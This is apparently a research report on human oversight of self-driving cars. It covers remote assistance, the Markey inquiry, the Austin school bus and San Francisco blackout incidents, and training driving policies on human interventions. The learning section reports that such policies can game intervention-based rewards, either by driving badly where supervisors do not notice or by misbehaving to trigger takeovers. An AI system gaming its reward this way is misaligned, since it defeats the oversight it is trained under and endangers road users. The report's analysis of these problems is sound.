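Hard braking is easier to count consistently than disengagements because it does not depend on anyone's judgement. But it measures what the software did, so a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian produces no such event. If the safety driver takes over and saves the pedestrian, the takeover will be reported only if the company classes it as a response to a system failure and not as a precaution. The new reports should contain fewer trivial cases, but they will not show a supervisor's miss rate either.

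### Cars with nobody aboard

Waymo (2026) compared its driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas over more than 220 million miles through March 2026. The cars were in 94% fewer crashes that caused a serious or fatal injury and 82% fewer that caused any injury, regardless of fault. Waymo estimates that this amounts to 47 fewer serious crashes, or about three instead of about 50. The company did the analysis itself, but Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, said that the consistent results across cities supported it.

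This record is the main evidence for the view that better software matters more than a human backup. Electrek compared the two companies in 2025, when Waymo's cars crashed once every 98,600 miles with no monitor aboard and Tesla's crashed once every 62,500 miles with one. The comparison was crude, but correcting it would favour Waymo, because Tesla's crash rate was understated and most of Waymo's crashes fell under the stricter reporting rule. Tesla's monitors did not make up for whatever advantage Waymo had.

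Waymo's results also leave little for a supervisor to improve. Its figures imply about 155 injury crashes, or one every 1.4 million miles, and other drivers presumably caused many of them. A supervisor who occasionally caused a crash by taking over needlessly could easily do more harm than good.

A comparison between two companies does not show what a supervisor adds to either company's software. Waymo removed its safety drivers only after long testing with them, so they were aboard when the software was at its worst. California's new rules require this sequence. A company must complete at least 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before it may test passenger cars without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Software that failed dangerously once every 10,000 miles on average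 would do so only about five times in that distance.

A fleet with a good average can also have serious weaknesses in particular situations. Waymo's analysis ended seven months before its cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, where an attentive safety driver would probably have turned away from the cones. Its driverless record also includes whatever Waymo's remote assistants contributed, so it does not measure the software alone.

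## Remote assistance: experiments, company disclosures and two failures

When the software of a driverless Waymo is uncertain about something, it sends a question to a remote assistant. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any moment for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. One person cannot watch that many cars, and Waymo does not expect its assistants to do so. They respond to requests, which works only if enough of them are free and they answer correctly and in time.

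### How a car asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern. The car sends an assistant a question about which lane the cones close. The assistant sees live video from the outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video. The assistant answers and then waits for the next request, which may come from a car in another city.

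Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, also limits its remote assistants to giving information and advice (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). If no assistant answers, the truck is supposed to do something safe by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Aurora was replying to Edward Markey, a US senator who questioned seven companies about remote assistance in February 2026. The companies' replies are the fullest public description of how it works.

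Waymo told Markey in its letter that the car stays in control and keeps reassessing the scene while it waits for an answer, and that it usually resolves the question before anyone replies. An answer takes "a matter of seconds", including the time to transmit the question and the reply. Waymo has tested each assistant on the kinds of request they may handle. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean.

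Some answers influence the car more than others. An assistant can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or draw a path for it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car meets a truck on a narrow, blocked street, and the assistant suggests making room by using a private driveway, which Waymo's cars normally avoid. The software checks the suggested path against what the sensors detect and can refuse it or wait. In this example, the car waits because a cyclist is about to ride into the path.

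Motional's cars stop first and propose a plan, which the assistant approves or replaces. May Mobility's assistants approve manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour. If advice does not solve the problem, the car stays where it stopped and the company may send someone to fetch it.

Waymo keeps a senior team in the United States to handle collisions and dealings with the police. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who needed to move a Waymo. The officer took about 30 seconds to get into the front seat, then nearly a minute, in contact with Waymo, to switch off automated driving and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the episode lasted under three minutes. That is a good result for a rare event, but it would be a long delay for a waiting ambulance.

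A request from the car's software directs the remote assistant's attention to a problem, but only as the request describes it. An assistant asked about cones, for example, may not look for anything else.

As self-driving cars improve, the easy questions for remote assistants probably disappear first. Motional told Markey that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that this share had since fallen to about 6% because its cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding things. Motional did not give the number of requests, so the share could have fallen because there were fewer requests about obstacles, more about other things, or both. If the main cause was fewer requests about obstacles, assistants now have less to do, but the remaining requests are on average more unusual.

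### Driving from a distance

Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that it allows remote driving, which it calls a last resort. A remote driver can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. Tesla's staff can also send simpler commands, such as a short nudge forwards or backwards.

The Austin crashes with a fence in July 2025 and a construction barricade in January 2026 happened just below that limit. In the first, the remote driver accelerated, turned left and mounted the kerb before hitting the fence. Electrek reports a similar crash in Houston in May 2026. A remote driver was getting a car out of a dead-end road when it went up a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

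Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but those reports cover only collisions. Tesla does not disclose how often its staff drive cars remotely, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for remote driving.

Motorhead reports that in four of Tesla's five remote-driver crashes up to September 2026, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself before the remote driver took over. Remote drivers therefore tend to take over in the most awkward places. Motorhead contrasts these crashes with more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021, none of which describes a remote driver operating the car, but those companies do not use remote drivers. If one of their cars crashed after following bad remote advice, the software would still have been driving, so the comparison does not establish that advising a car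 is safer than driving it remotely.

Low speed limits both the damage from remote driving and the effect of delay. Remote drivers see the street as it was a fraction of a second ago, and their commands take time to reach the car. If the signal takes 150 milliseconds each way, the delay is 0.3 seconds, not counting the driver's reaction time. In those 0.3 seconds the car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph, 4 metres at 30 mph and nearly 9 metres at 65 mph.

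Delay can make steering clumsy, but it is unlikely to fully explain the crashes because the fence and the barricade were not moving. The remote drivers may have seen too little of the space around the car, or misjudged its movement because they could not feel it. Tesla's short crash narratives do not include enough detail to determine the cause.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has built a tool for a car that has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. An assistant could use it to prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

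### How many cars one person can watch

Some companies want one person to watch several cars remotely and notice when one of them needs help. That person would again have to catch unflagged failures, but in several cars at once. Earlier estimates of how many cars or robots one person can supervise range from two to 12, partly because researchers did not separate watching from resolving problems.

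In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), an experiment at Coventry University, 24 participants watched between three and nine simulated cars drive through a suburban area modelled on Coventry. They only had to decide whether a car needed manual intervention and, if it did, pass it to a separate remote operator.

Participants best understood what was happening when they watched five cars, and they monitored best with five to seven. The paper concludes that people can cope with a temporary surge to nine without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that performance in the same experiment "dropped considerably" at nine. Both may be right, because with only 24 participants a noticeable drop could fail to reach statistical significance, but five is the safer number to plan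 with either way.

People who watched only three cars often intervened when they did not need to. The university suggests that the task was too easy and made them over-alert. According to the underload account of vigilance, an easy task should instead make people miss problems. But volunteers in a short experiment may be more likely to look for something to do than an employee six months into the same job.

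Participants took 13 seconds on average to respond. A car at 30 mph travels about 174 metres in that time, so a remote watcher this slow cannot prevent an imminent crash, but can still help a car that has stopped safely and is stuck. The participants were experienced drivers with little practice in monitoring. Trained staff might be faster, but they would have to be several times faster to replace a safety driver.

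Waymo would need 600 people on duty at once, instead of 70, to watch all 3,000 of its cars at five cars per person. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to rely on the cars to request help, or to give each person more cars than the experiment supports.

*What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), a review from Coventry, reports that some commercial plans have one person supervising more than 30 vehicles. It argues that these plans optimistically assume that a remote worker can easily replace a safety driver. Remote staff have poorer situation awareness, the connection delays what they see and do, and they have to divide their attention between vehicles. The review concludes that the industry should ask which remote tasks are suitable for people, not only whether remote operation is technically possible. It discusses remote monitoring, assistance and driving together, but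 the case against them is not equally strong, because divided attention mainly affects people monitoring several cars and delay mainly affects people driving remotely. An assistant who answers one question at a time about a stationary car largely avoids both problems.

### What seven companies told a senator

Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Every company refused to disclose how often its remote assistants intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the replies.

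The companies gave different reasons for not disclosing the figure. Aurora said the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that the figures would mislead because companies count interventions differently. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the number of requests is not material because its cars resolve most of them unaided.

May Mobility's argument is reasonable, since California's disengagement reports had the same problem. But Waymo could have reported how often an assistant's answer changed what a car did, which Markey had also asked. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much the assistants contribute to Waymo's good safety record. It would also help cities judge what will happen if assistants become unavailable.

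The companies were more open about how long a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. The table gives the one-way delays in Markey's report, with a dash where the report has no figure.

| Company | Typical delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, assistants in the United States | 150 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Waymo, assistants abroad | 250 | – |
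| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to the car | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. No research or federal standard gives a similar limit for remote assistance, so each company has chosen its own. The report treats the variation between companies as a serious risk, which seems exaggerated for advice to a stationary car, because the assistant takes seconds to think and an extra tenth of a second adds little. Delay matters more when the car is moving, or when a worst-case delay of half a second signals that the connection is about to fail.

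Delay matters most for Tesla, because its staff can drive the cars remotely, but the company gave no figure for it. Tesla said only that its system checks connection quality before accepting commands.

Waymo was the only company with assistants abroad. About half of its assistants work in two cities in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. In his report, Markey objected that road rules differ between countries. Waymo replied that it trains these assistants in local American rules, retrains everyone every six months and keeps the most complex and urgent work in the United States. It also argued that delay depends more on a signal's route through the network than on distance, since its two American centres have the same delay despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's staff countered that the signal takes two-thirds longer to reach the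 assistants abroad.

The question of road rules is more serious. Many requests are about what a sign, a signal or a row of cones means, and an American driving test covers some of that knowledge. Waymo's own training may cover it better, but outsiders have little information to judge it by. Waymo says that TÜV SÜD, a certification organisation, audited the programme in 2025 and found that it followed the industry's best practice. Such an audit checks training and procedures but does not show how often assistants answer correctly.

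The replies also show that the companies manage fatigue differently. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts. Tesla's typically do seven and a half hours of active work, with two 15-minute breaks and a lunch break. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Waymo's assistants can log out whenever they need a rest. Laboratory research on vigilance does not show which of these is best, because it mostly studied people who watched continuously, while assistants work in short bursts.

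Every company assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the remote assistant had seen outdated pictures. By the companies' account, a bad answer delays the car but does not make it less safe, because the software drives and the assistant only advises it.

The argument holds for advice that the software can check. If an assistant suggests a path and the sensors detect a cyclist in it, the software can reject the path on good evidence. But a car often requests help because its software cannot resolve a situation from its own sensor data, and then it has much less to check the answer against.

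### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. It flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms (stop signs that swing out from its side). Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video from the bus to reconstruct what followed.

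An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

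The software had correctly stopped the car, and a person's wrong answer then led to a violation. Such an answer, like a needless takeover, can create a new danger, but here the person was responding to a request from the car.

Markey's report suggests that the assistant may have lacked an American driving licence or received outdated information, but neither is likely. The assistant was in Michigan, and only assistants abroad lack American licences. The bus had its stop arms out before the question and after the answer, so a short delay in the pictures would have made no difference.

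The NTSB has not yet explained the mistake. Four cars had driven past the bus by the time the assistant answered, which may have made it look as if the signals were off. Waymo measures its assistants' handling time as well as their correctness, which could encourage quick answers. The assistant may also have come to expect "no" if most of these questions are about buses without active signals, as people in the dashcam experiments did when hazards were rare.

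It is easy to see why the software accepted the answer. Suppose that it had put the chance of active signals at 70%, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. Both figures are invented. After a "no", the chance that the signals are active is

0.7 × 0.01 ÷ (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 2%

Software programmed to treat its assistants as this reliable will nearly always follow their answers. To guard against the 2% of answers that are wrong, it would have to wait behind a school bus until it was almost certain that passing was allowed, and it would then sometimes wait behind a bus that had merely parked. It could also ask a second assistant. If the two answers were independent, both would very rarely be wrong, but two people looking at the same video may well make the same mistake.

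Waymo's problems with school buses go beyond this answer. NHTSA opened an investigation (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025) after a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a bus in September 2025 and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software update that it said it had finished in November. But CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least two dozen violations in Austin, including at least four after the update.

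Waymo replied that there had been no collisions and that its cars handle school buses better than people do, noting that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. That comparison means little without the number of times each group encountered a school bus. A back-of-the-envelope calculation in Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* suggests that Waymo's record may be about ten times worse than that of human drivers.

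On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes the defect as one that could make cars pass a bus after slowing down or stopping. The car on East Oltorf Street did the same, but it was acting on a remote assistant's answer. NHTSA has not yet determined the causes of the other violations, and some may also involve an assistant's answer.

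Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, at least for Austin, where cameras on the buses record violations. In Atlanta, Koopman notes, someone has to see and report a violation. The NTSB's final report will probably not appear before 2027.

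### A blackout in San Francisco

On the afternoon of 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. According to Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area. Many of them stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports the evening's text messages between Mayor Lurie and Waymo's chief executive. At 5.46 pm, Lurie wrote that a Waymo was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. Waymo stopped its service at 6 pm. Lurie kept sending the locations of stranded cars, and at 8.24 pm the chief executive replied that all of them were clear.

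Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights on the day of a blackout. But the software sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. The blackout produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

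CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that officials at a city hearing in March 2026 counted 63 reported cases of cars stopped in junctions. That is fewer than one for every 100 dark junctions that Waymo's cars crossed, although some cases may have gone unreported. The cars caused harm because of where they stopped and because they stopped at the same time.

CBS News also gives another explanation, that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with the company. Most of them then pulled over and parked, while others stayed in junctions. More assistants would have helped with a backlog of requests, but not with a lost connection. Both explanations may be true, for different cars. Waymo's own account supports the backlog explanation, and its representatives told the hearing that the system had been overwhelmed.

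In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, raises a third possibility, that assistants did respond but the cars rejected their advice. He also asks whether a car waiting in a traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition. Smith thinks that if a car stops where a human driver would not, Level 3 may fit it better than Level 4, because it depends on a person to get it out of danger.

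### How a backlog grows

A modest rise in requests can overwhelm a staff that normally has plenty of time. Waymo has confirmed that it had about 3,000 cars and 70 assistants in February 2026, but it has not disclosed how often cars ask for help. Suppose that each car asks once an hour and each request occupies an assistant for one minute. Given the fleet's weekly mileage, that would be about one request every eight miles.

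The fleet then sends 50 requests a minute, which keeps 50 of the 70 assistants busy. If the requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the standard formula for queues predicts that only about one request in 200 waits for a free assistant.

If the cars request help twice as often, they send 100 requests a minute. The assistants can answer 70, so the backlog grows by 30 every minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request will wait more than four minutes for an answer. After an hour, 1,800 cars are waiting, and the wait is about 26 minutes. Even if the cars then went back to requesting help once an hour, the assistants could answer only 20 more requests a minute than they received, and would need another 90 minutes to clear the backlog.

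In this example, the assistants can handle up to 70 requests a minute, 40% above the usual number. If requests arrive faster than that, the delay grows for as long as the surge lasts. A company that had only seen ordinary days would notice almost no waiting and could easily conclude that it had enough staff.

One city alone can cause such a surge. Waymo had about 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). If the 1,700 outside the Bay Area had kept requesting help once an hour, they would have occupied 28 assistants. The 800 in the Bay Area would have overwhelmed the other 42 by requesting help once every 19 minutes. Cars in Phoenix or Atlanta that needed the same assistants would then have had to wait too.

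The example overstates the problem in some ways. Waymo says that an exchange usually lasts only seconds, and a car that resolves the problem itself leaves the queue. But some of the 70 belong to the team that handles collisions and the police, and not every assistant may answer every kind of question. Waiting cars can also create more requests. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, each of which might then need help, and thinks that poor sorting of requests can make delays spiral. A car in the way of a fire engine should not have to wait behind cars that asked for help earlier.

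In ordinary operation, cars request help at different times and for unrelated reasons, so total demand is fairly predictable. Waymo bases its staffing on expected mileage and past requests by city and time of day, which works well in these conditions. A blackout makes hundreds of cars request help at once for the same reason. Floods and earthquakes would too, and an earthquake could also damage the mobile network.

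Experts disagree about what to do. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Cyprus Mail that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco argued after the city hearing that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and that less human interference would make them safer.

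Waymo mostly chose to reduce how often its cars request confirmation. It had introduced the requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and it has since given the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This reduces the assistants' workload but also removes a check. The effect on safety depends on how often the assistants were preventing mistakes and how often they were causing them, and Waymo has published neither figure. Zoox told Markey that it monitors its assistants' workload. It said that if they have too much to do, it will call in more staff or put fewer robotaxis on the road, but cars are harder to remove quickly when the streets are already jammed.

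As fleets grow, companies will need more remote assistants unless requests for help become less frequent. Claims Journal carried reports in October 2026 that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000 cars. At its February ratio of assistants to cars, it would need about 470 assistants on duty at any moment. Waymo expects each car to need help less often, and says requests per mile have already fallen materially. If so, it could manage with fewer assistants per car on ordinary days, but with a larger fleet, more cars could need help at once when a city's traffic lights fail.

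Regulators had not settled the matter by late 2026. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also announced a bill on where assistants work, what qualifications they need, how long signals may take and what companies must report. Stalled Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock in San Francisco during the 4 July celebrations in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Mayor Lurie then asked California for statewide standards for robotaxis during major events and emergencies. Later that month, a member of Congress proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, according to Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026).

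## Learning experiments: human interventions as training data

When a safety driver takes over, the car can record what the software was about to do and what the driver did instead. Engineers train driving software on these records, so one intervention may also prevent later failures. This training, like crash prevention, depends on the driver's attention. If the driver doesn't correct a failure, the record contains no example of the right action, and some training methods treat the failure as good driving.

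### Imitation and reinforcement

A self-driving car's policy is the part of its software that chooses its next action. Imitation learning trains the policy to do what a person did in the same situation. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, uses recordings of people driving. Good drivers rarely stray towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. Once a small error takes the car into a situation the recordings don't cover, the policy makes larger errors. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) note in *RLIF* that the accumulated error can grow with the square of the length of the drive, so doubling the length can quadruple the error.

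In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time, usually by estimating the value of each action, meaning the total reward likely to follow, with later rewards counting a little less. The method needs no human examples, and the policy may end up better than any person. But somebody has to decide how much to penalize a collision and how much to reward a quick trip. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) also point out in *Trial without Error* that a policy that starts from nothing learns that an action is catastrophic only by trying it or something similar.

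### From a takeover to a training signal

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, an algorithm that addresses the weakness of behavioural cloning by letting the unfinished policy drive. An expert supplies the right action for each situation the policy gets into. Engineers add these situations and actions to the training data, train a new policy and repeat. The paper tested the algorithm on a racing game with a human expert.

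DAgger works poorly with human experts. At each moment, something like a weighted coin toss decides whether the car follows the expert or the policy, so the car responds to the expert's steering only some of the time. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues argue in *HG-DAgger* (2018) that this feels like a lag in the controls, which leads people to overcorrect and therefore give worse examples.

In Kelly and colleagues' version, the person decides when to take over and keeps control until handing it back. Only the person's driving during these recoveries is added to the training data. They tested the method on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart. Each policy began with 10,000 examples of human driving and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, judged by how often the car left the road or hit something, the new method learned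 faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioural cloning. In the test on a real car, the obstacles were still simulated. An expert who could see them steered with a second wheel while a safety driver watched the actual road. Kelly and colleagues warn in a footnote that their method does not suit tasks in which the expert cannot quickly identify and react to danger.

Luo and colleagues start from the idea that people are often better at noticing a mistake than at correcting it. Their example is a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A policy that imitated the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning to avoid such situations. Their method therefore gives a reward of −1 to the action just before an intervention and 0 to every other action, regardless of whether the correction was good. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that causes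 fewer interventions. In simulated tasks with simulated supervisors, the method performed on average two to three times as well as the best variant of DAgger, and its advantage was larger when the supervisor was unskilled. They also tested it with a person supervising a robot arm.

The method works only if people are more likely to intervene when the policy is doing badly. A policy trained to avoid interventions can succeed by driving well, but also by driving badly in ways that supervisors don't notice.

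In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) assign a value of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the action it replaced. Any other action gets a value slightly below that of the best action available in the next situation. Values therefore spread backwards from the takeovers to the ordinary driving around them, and no one has to define a reward. People trained policies this way using a gamepad, steering wheel or keyboard, in settings that included the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

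Peng and colleagues tried a simpler scheme that gave the policy a reward of +1 whenever the person was in control. The policy learned nothing useful, however much the person helped. They explain that it could collect the most reward by always misbehaving, so that the person always took over.

### A car that learned on a university campus

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, used this approach to train a real vehicle on the roads of Tianjin University. The policy starts with random behaviour. At each step it proposes a steering angle and an acceleration. If the supervisor does nothing, the vehicle carries out the proposal, and the computer stores it in one memory along with the situation before and after. If the supervisor takes over, the vehicle follows the supervisor, and the computer stores both the proposal and the supervisor's action in a second memory.

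The system trains while the vehicle drives. It draws examples from both memories, moves the value of the supervisor's actions towards +1 and the value of rejected actions towards −1, and spreads these values to the remaining steps. It then adjusts the policy towards higher-valued actions, keeping some randomness so that the policy continues to explore. The main change from the method of Peng and colleagues is that the system estimates a range of possible values for each action instead of a single number, which helps it allow for uncertainty.

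Li and colleagues first tested the system in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, where people supervised it using a gaming steering wheel. They trained it on 20 road layouts and tested it on ten others. The table compares it with several alternatives. The collision figures are the total safety cost during training, which rises by one with each collision.

| Method | Training steps | Steps driven by a person | Collisions in training | Test trips completed |
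|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a person | 1,000,000 | 0 | 7,440 | 77% |
| Behavioural cloning | 50,000 | 50,000 | – | 0% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 34,900 | 56 | 30% |
| Proxy value propagation | 50,000 | 15,700 | 34 | 80% |
| Li and colleagues' system | 50,000 | 14,800 | 32 | 83% |
| A person driving throughout | – | 50,000 | 23 | 97% |

With human supervision, the system needed a twentieth of the driving that reinforcement learning alone needed and had less than a two-hundredth of the collisions. Its lead over plain proxy value propagation is too small to be conclusive, since there were only three runs and their results varied by several percentage points. It also performed much worse than the person, failing to complete about one trip in six.

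The person drove for 30% of the training steps. Someone who has to take over that often has little chance to become complacent, so the result is weak evidence of how well people would supervise software that fails once in 400 hours.

Li and colleagues set the real vehicle's training at 100,000 steps. At ten steps a second this comes to 2.8 hours, although they put it at about two. A driver could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. During the first 10,000 steps the vehicle behaved almost randomly and the driver intervened often. Interventions fell until about step 40,000, then rose sharply around step 50,000, when the researchers introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By step 80,000, the vehicle could complete the route without help. It then drove a second route that it had not trained on, where it got past a stationary vehicle and through a busy intersection.

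The vehicle learned an impressive amount from a few hours of supervision, but the training was far too short to include many edge cases. A hazard that occurs once in 400 hours had less than a 1% chance of appearing. Li and colleagues also describe the test drives without giving a failure rate. The policy did not learn to interpret the scene, because other software detected the obstacles and reduced them to 240 distances around the vehicle. Those distances contain no information about what a police officer's gesture or a flashing light on a school bus means.

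### Late interventions and silence

These methods rely on a supervisor who watches constantly and steps in on time. Most also need the supervisor to act well once they take over, though the method of Luo and colleagues does not. Proxy value propagation also assumes that the supervisor approves of any behavior they do not interrupt. Peng and colleagues write that "lack of intervention indicates alignment with human preferences". *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) finds the same assumption in other research on correcting robots, along with the assumption that people can accurately tell when a correction is necessary.

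Suppose a car starts to drift towards a cyclist and the supervisor takes over 1.5 seconds later. At ten decisions a second, the car has by then made 15 unsafe decisions without any objection. The consequences depend on the method:

- HG-DAgger discards all 15. The policy learns how to get away from a cyclist who is already close, but not to keep its distance in the first place.
- The method of Luo and colleagues gives the last of the 15 a reward of −1 and the other 14 a reward of 0. Reinforcement learning can then pass some of the blame back to the earlier decisions.
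- Proxy value propagation stores all 15 as acceptable. At the moment of the takeover, the best available action is the supervisor's, with a value of +1. If each step back in time multiplies the value by 0.99, a common choice, the last unsafe decision moves towards a value of 0.99 and the first towards 0.86. The unsafe decisions therefore look nearly as good as the supervisor's own.

In practice, the third result may be less bad. A neural network tends to give similar values to similar actions, so the −1 for the actions the supervisor overrode also lowers the value of the drift that came before. Which effect is stronger depends on how the network is trained.

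A missed failure is worse than a late intervention because it gives the computer no example of a mistake. If the car takes six seconds to drive past a stopped school bus and the supervisor does not react, the computer records 60 acceptable decisions. If supervisors missed 28% of such cases, as the drivers in Gothenburg did with the obstacle on the test track, those cases would teach the policy that passing the bus is fine. Engineers will usually investigate a crash and can correct its labels afterwards, so the false approvals that remain come mainly from failures that did no harm.

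If a self-driving car makes ten decisions a second and fails once every 400 hours, a failure begins at about one decision in 14 million. Learning from so few examples is already hard, a problem known as the curse of rarity. These examples are also the most likely to be mislabeled, because people miss a larger share of hazards when hazards are rare.

Even when a supervisor is attentive, not intervening does not necessarily mean approval. *MILE* (2025) notes that people are less likely to intervene when a robot handles a plastic jar than a glass one, because a mistake would do less damage, although the robot's action may be just as bad. It also points out that people must decide whether to intervene based on what they expect the robot to do, before they see what it does. A supervisor who expects the car to brake will let it continue, and the computer will record its failure to brake as approved.

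A takeover can reflect the steps that led up to it rather than the car's last action. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real human interventions and found that people tended to take over when progress had stalled or reversed. On average, the action the software was about to take was about as good when people intervened as when they did not. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) treats the moment of intervention as a sign of how much error a person will tolerate, but tolerance also depends on the employer. The Chinese company that wanted slower takeovers and the manager who wanted immediate ones would have produced different labels for identical driving.

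*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) tries to correct for late reactions, which may occur because supervisors are distracted or because some small errors become noticeable only after they accumulate. Its method examines a longer stretch of driving before each takeover and infers which actions led to it, without penalising the harmless ones in between. Supervisors do not need to state their delay precisely, which people are often bad at estimating. The method could correct many of the 15 mislabelled decisions in the cyclist example, but it cannot help with the school bus, because there was no takeover to trace back from.

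### Software that decides when to ask

Several recent systems let the software request help, so that nobody has to watch all the time. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) shows in the MetaDrive simulator that requests made whenever the software's uncertainty passes a fixed threshold do not match the moments when a human-style supervisor would step in. This method also does not adapt as the policy improves. The paper's alternative learns to imitate people's decisions to intervene and requests help accordingly.

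In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the car a model that predicts what will happen over the next few moments. The system combines the predicted chance of a safety violation with the model's uncertainty to calculate a risk score. When the score passes a threshold, an expert takes over, and the policy trains on the expert's actions. The threshold falls when recent predictions have been poor, so the car hands over sooner in unfamiliar surroundings.

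The system was tested on 100 scenarios that it had not seen in training, all based on Waymo's recordings of real traffic. When the surrounding drivers were made to behave more dangerously, it crashed in 13% of the scenarios, compared with 44% for ordinary reinforcement learning. In another test, the car was switched to a new route two-thirds of the way through training. Its risk score and the number of handovers rose immediately, then fell as the policy adapted.

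The results are good, but the expert in most of these tests was another trained policy, and on the new route that policy had already trained on the route. The experiment therefore tests whether a car benefits from asking an expert who knows the answer. It leaves out how hard it would be for a person to step into an unfamiliar situation at short notice.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, had people correct three driving systems with a keyboard in CARLA, another simulator. Training on the corrections raised the systems' driving scores by 32% to 47%. The finished software estimates the probability that a person would take over and gives more weight to what it has learned from people when that probability is high. The original systems handled straight roads so well that people had to intervene only at intersections and in turns. This left too few examples, so the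 researchers had to add artificial variations of them.

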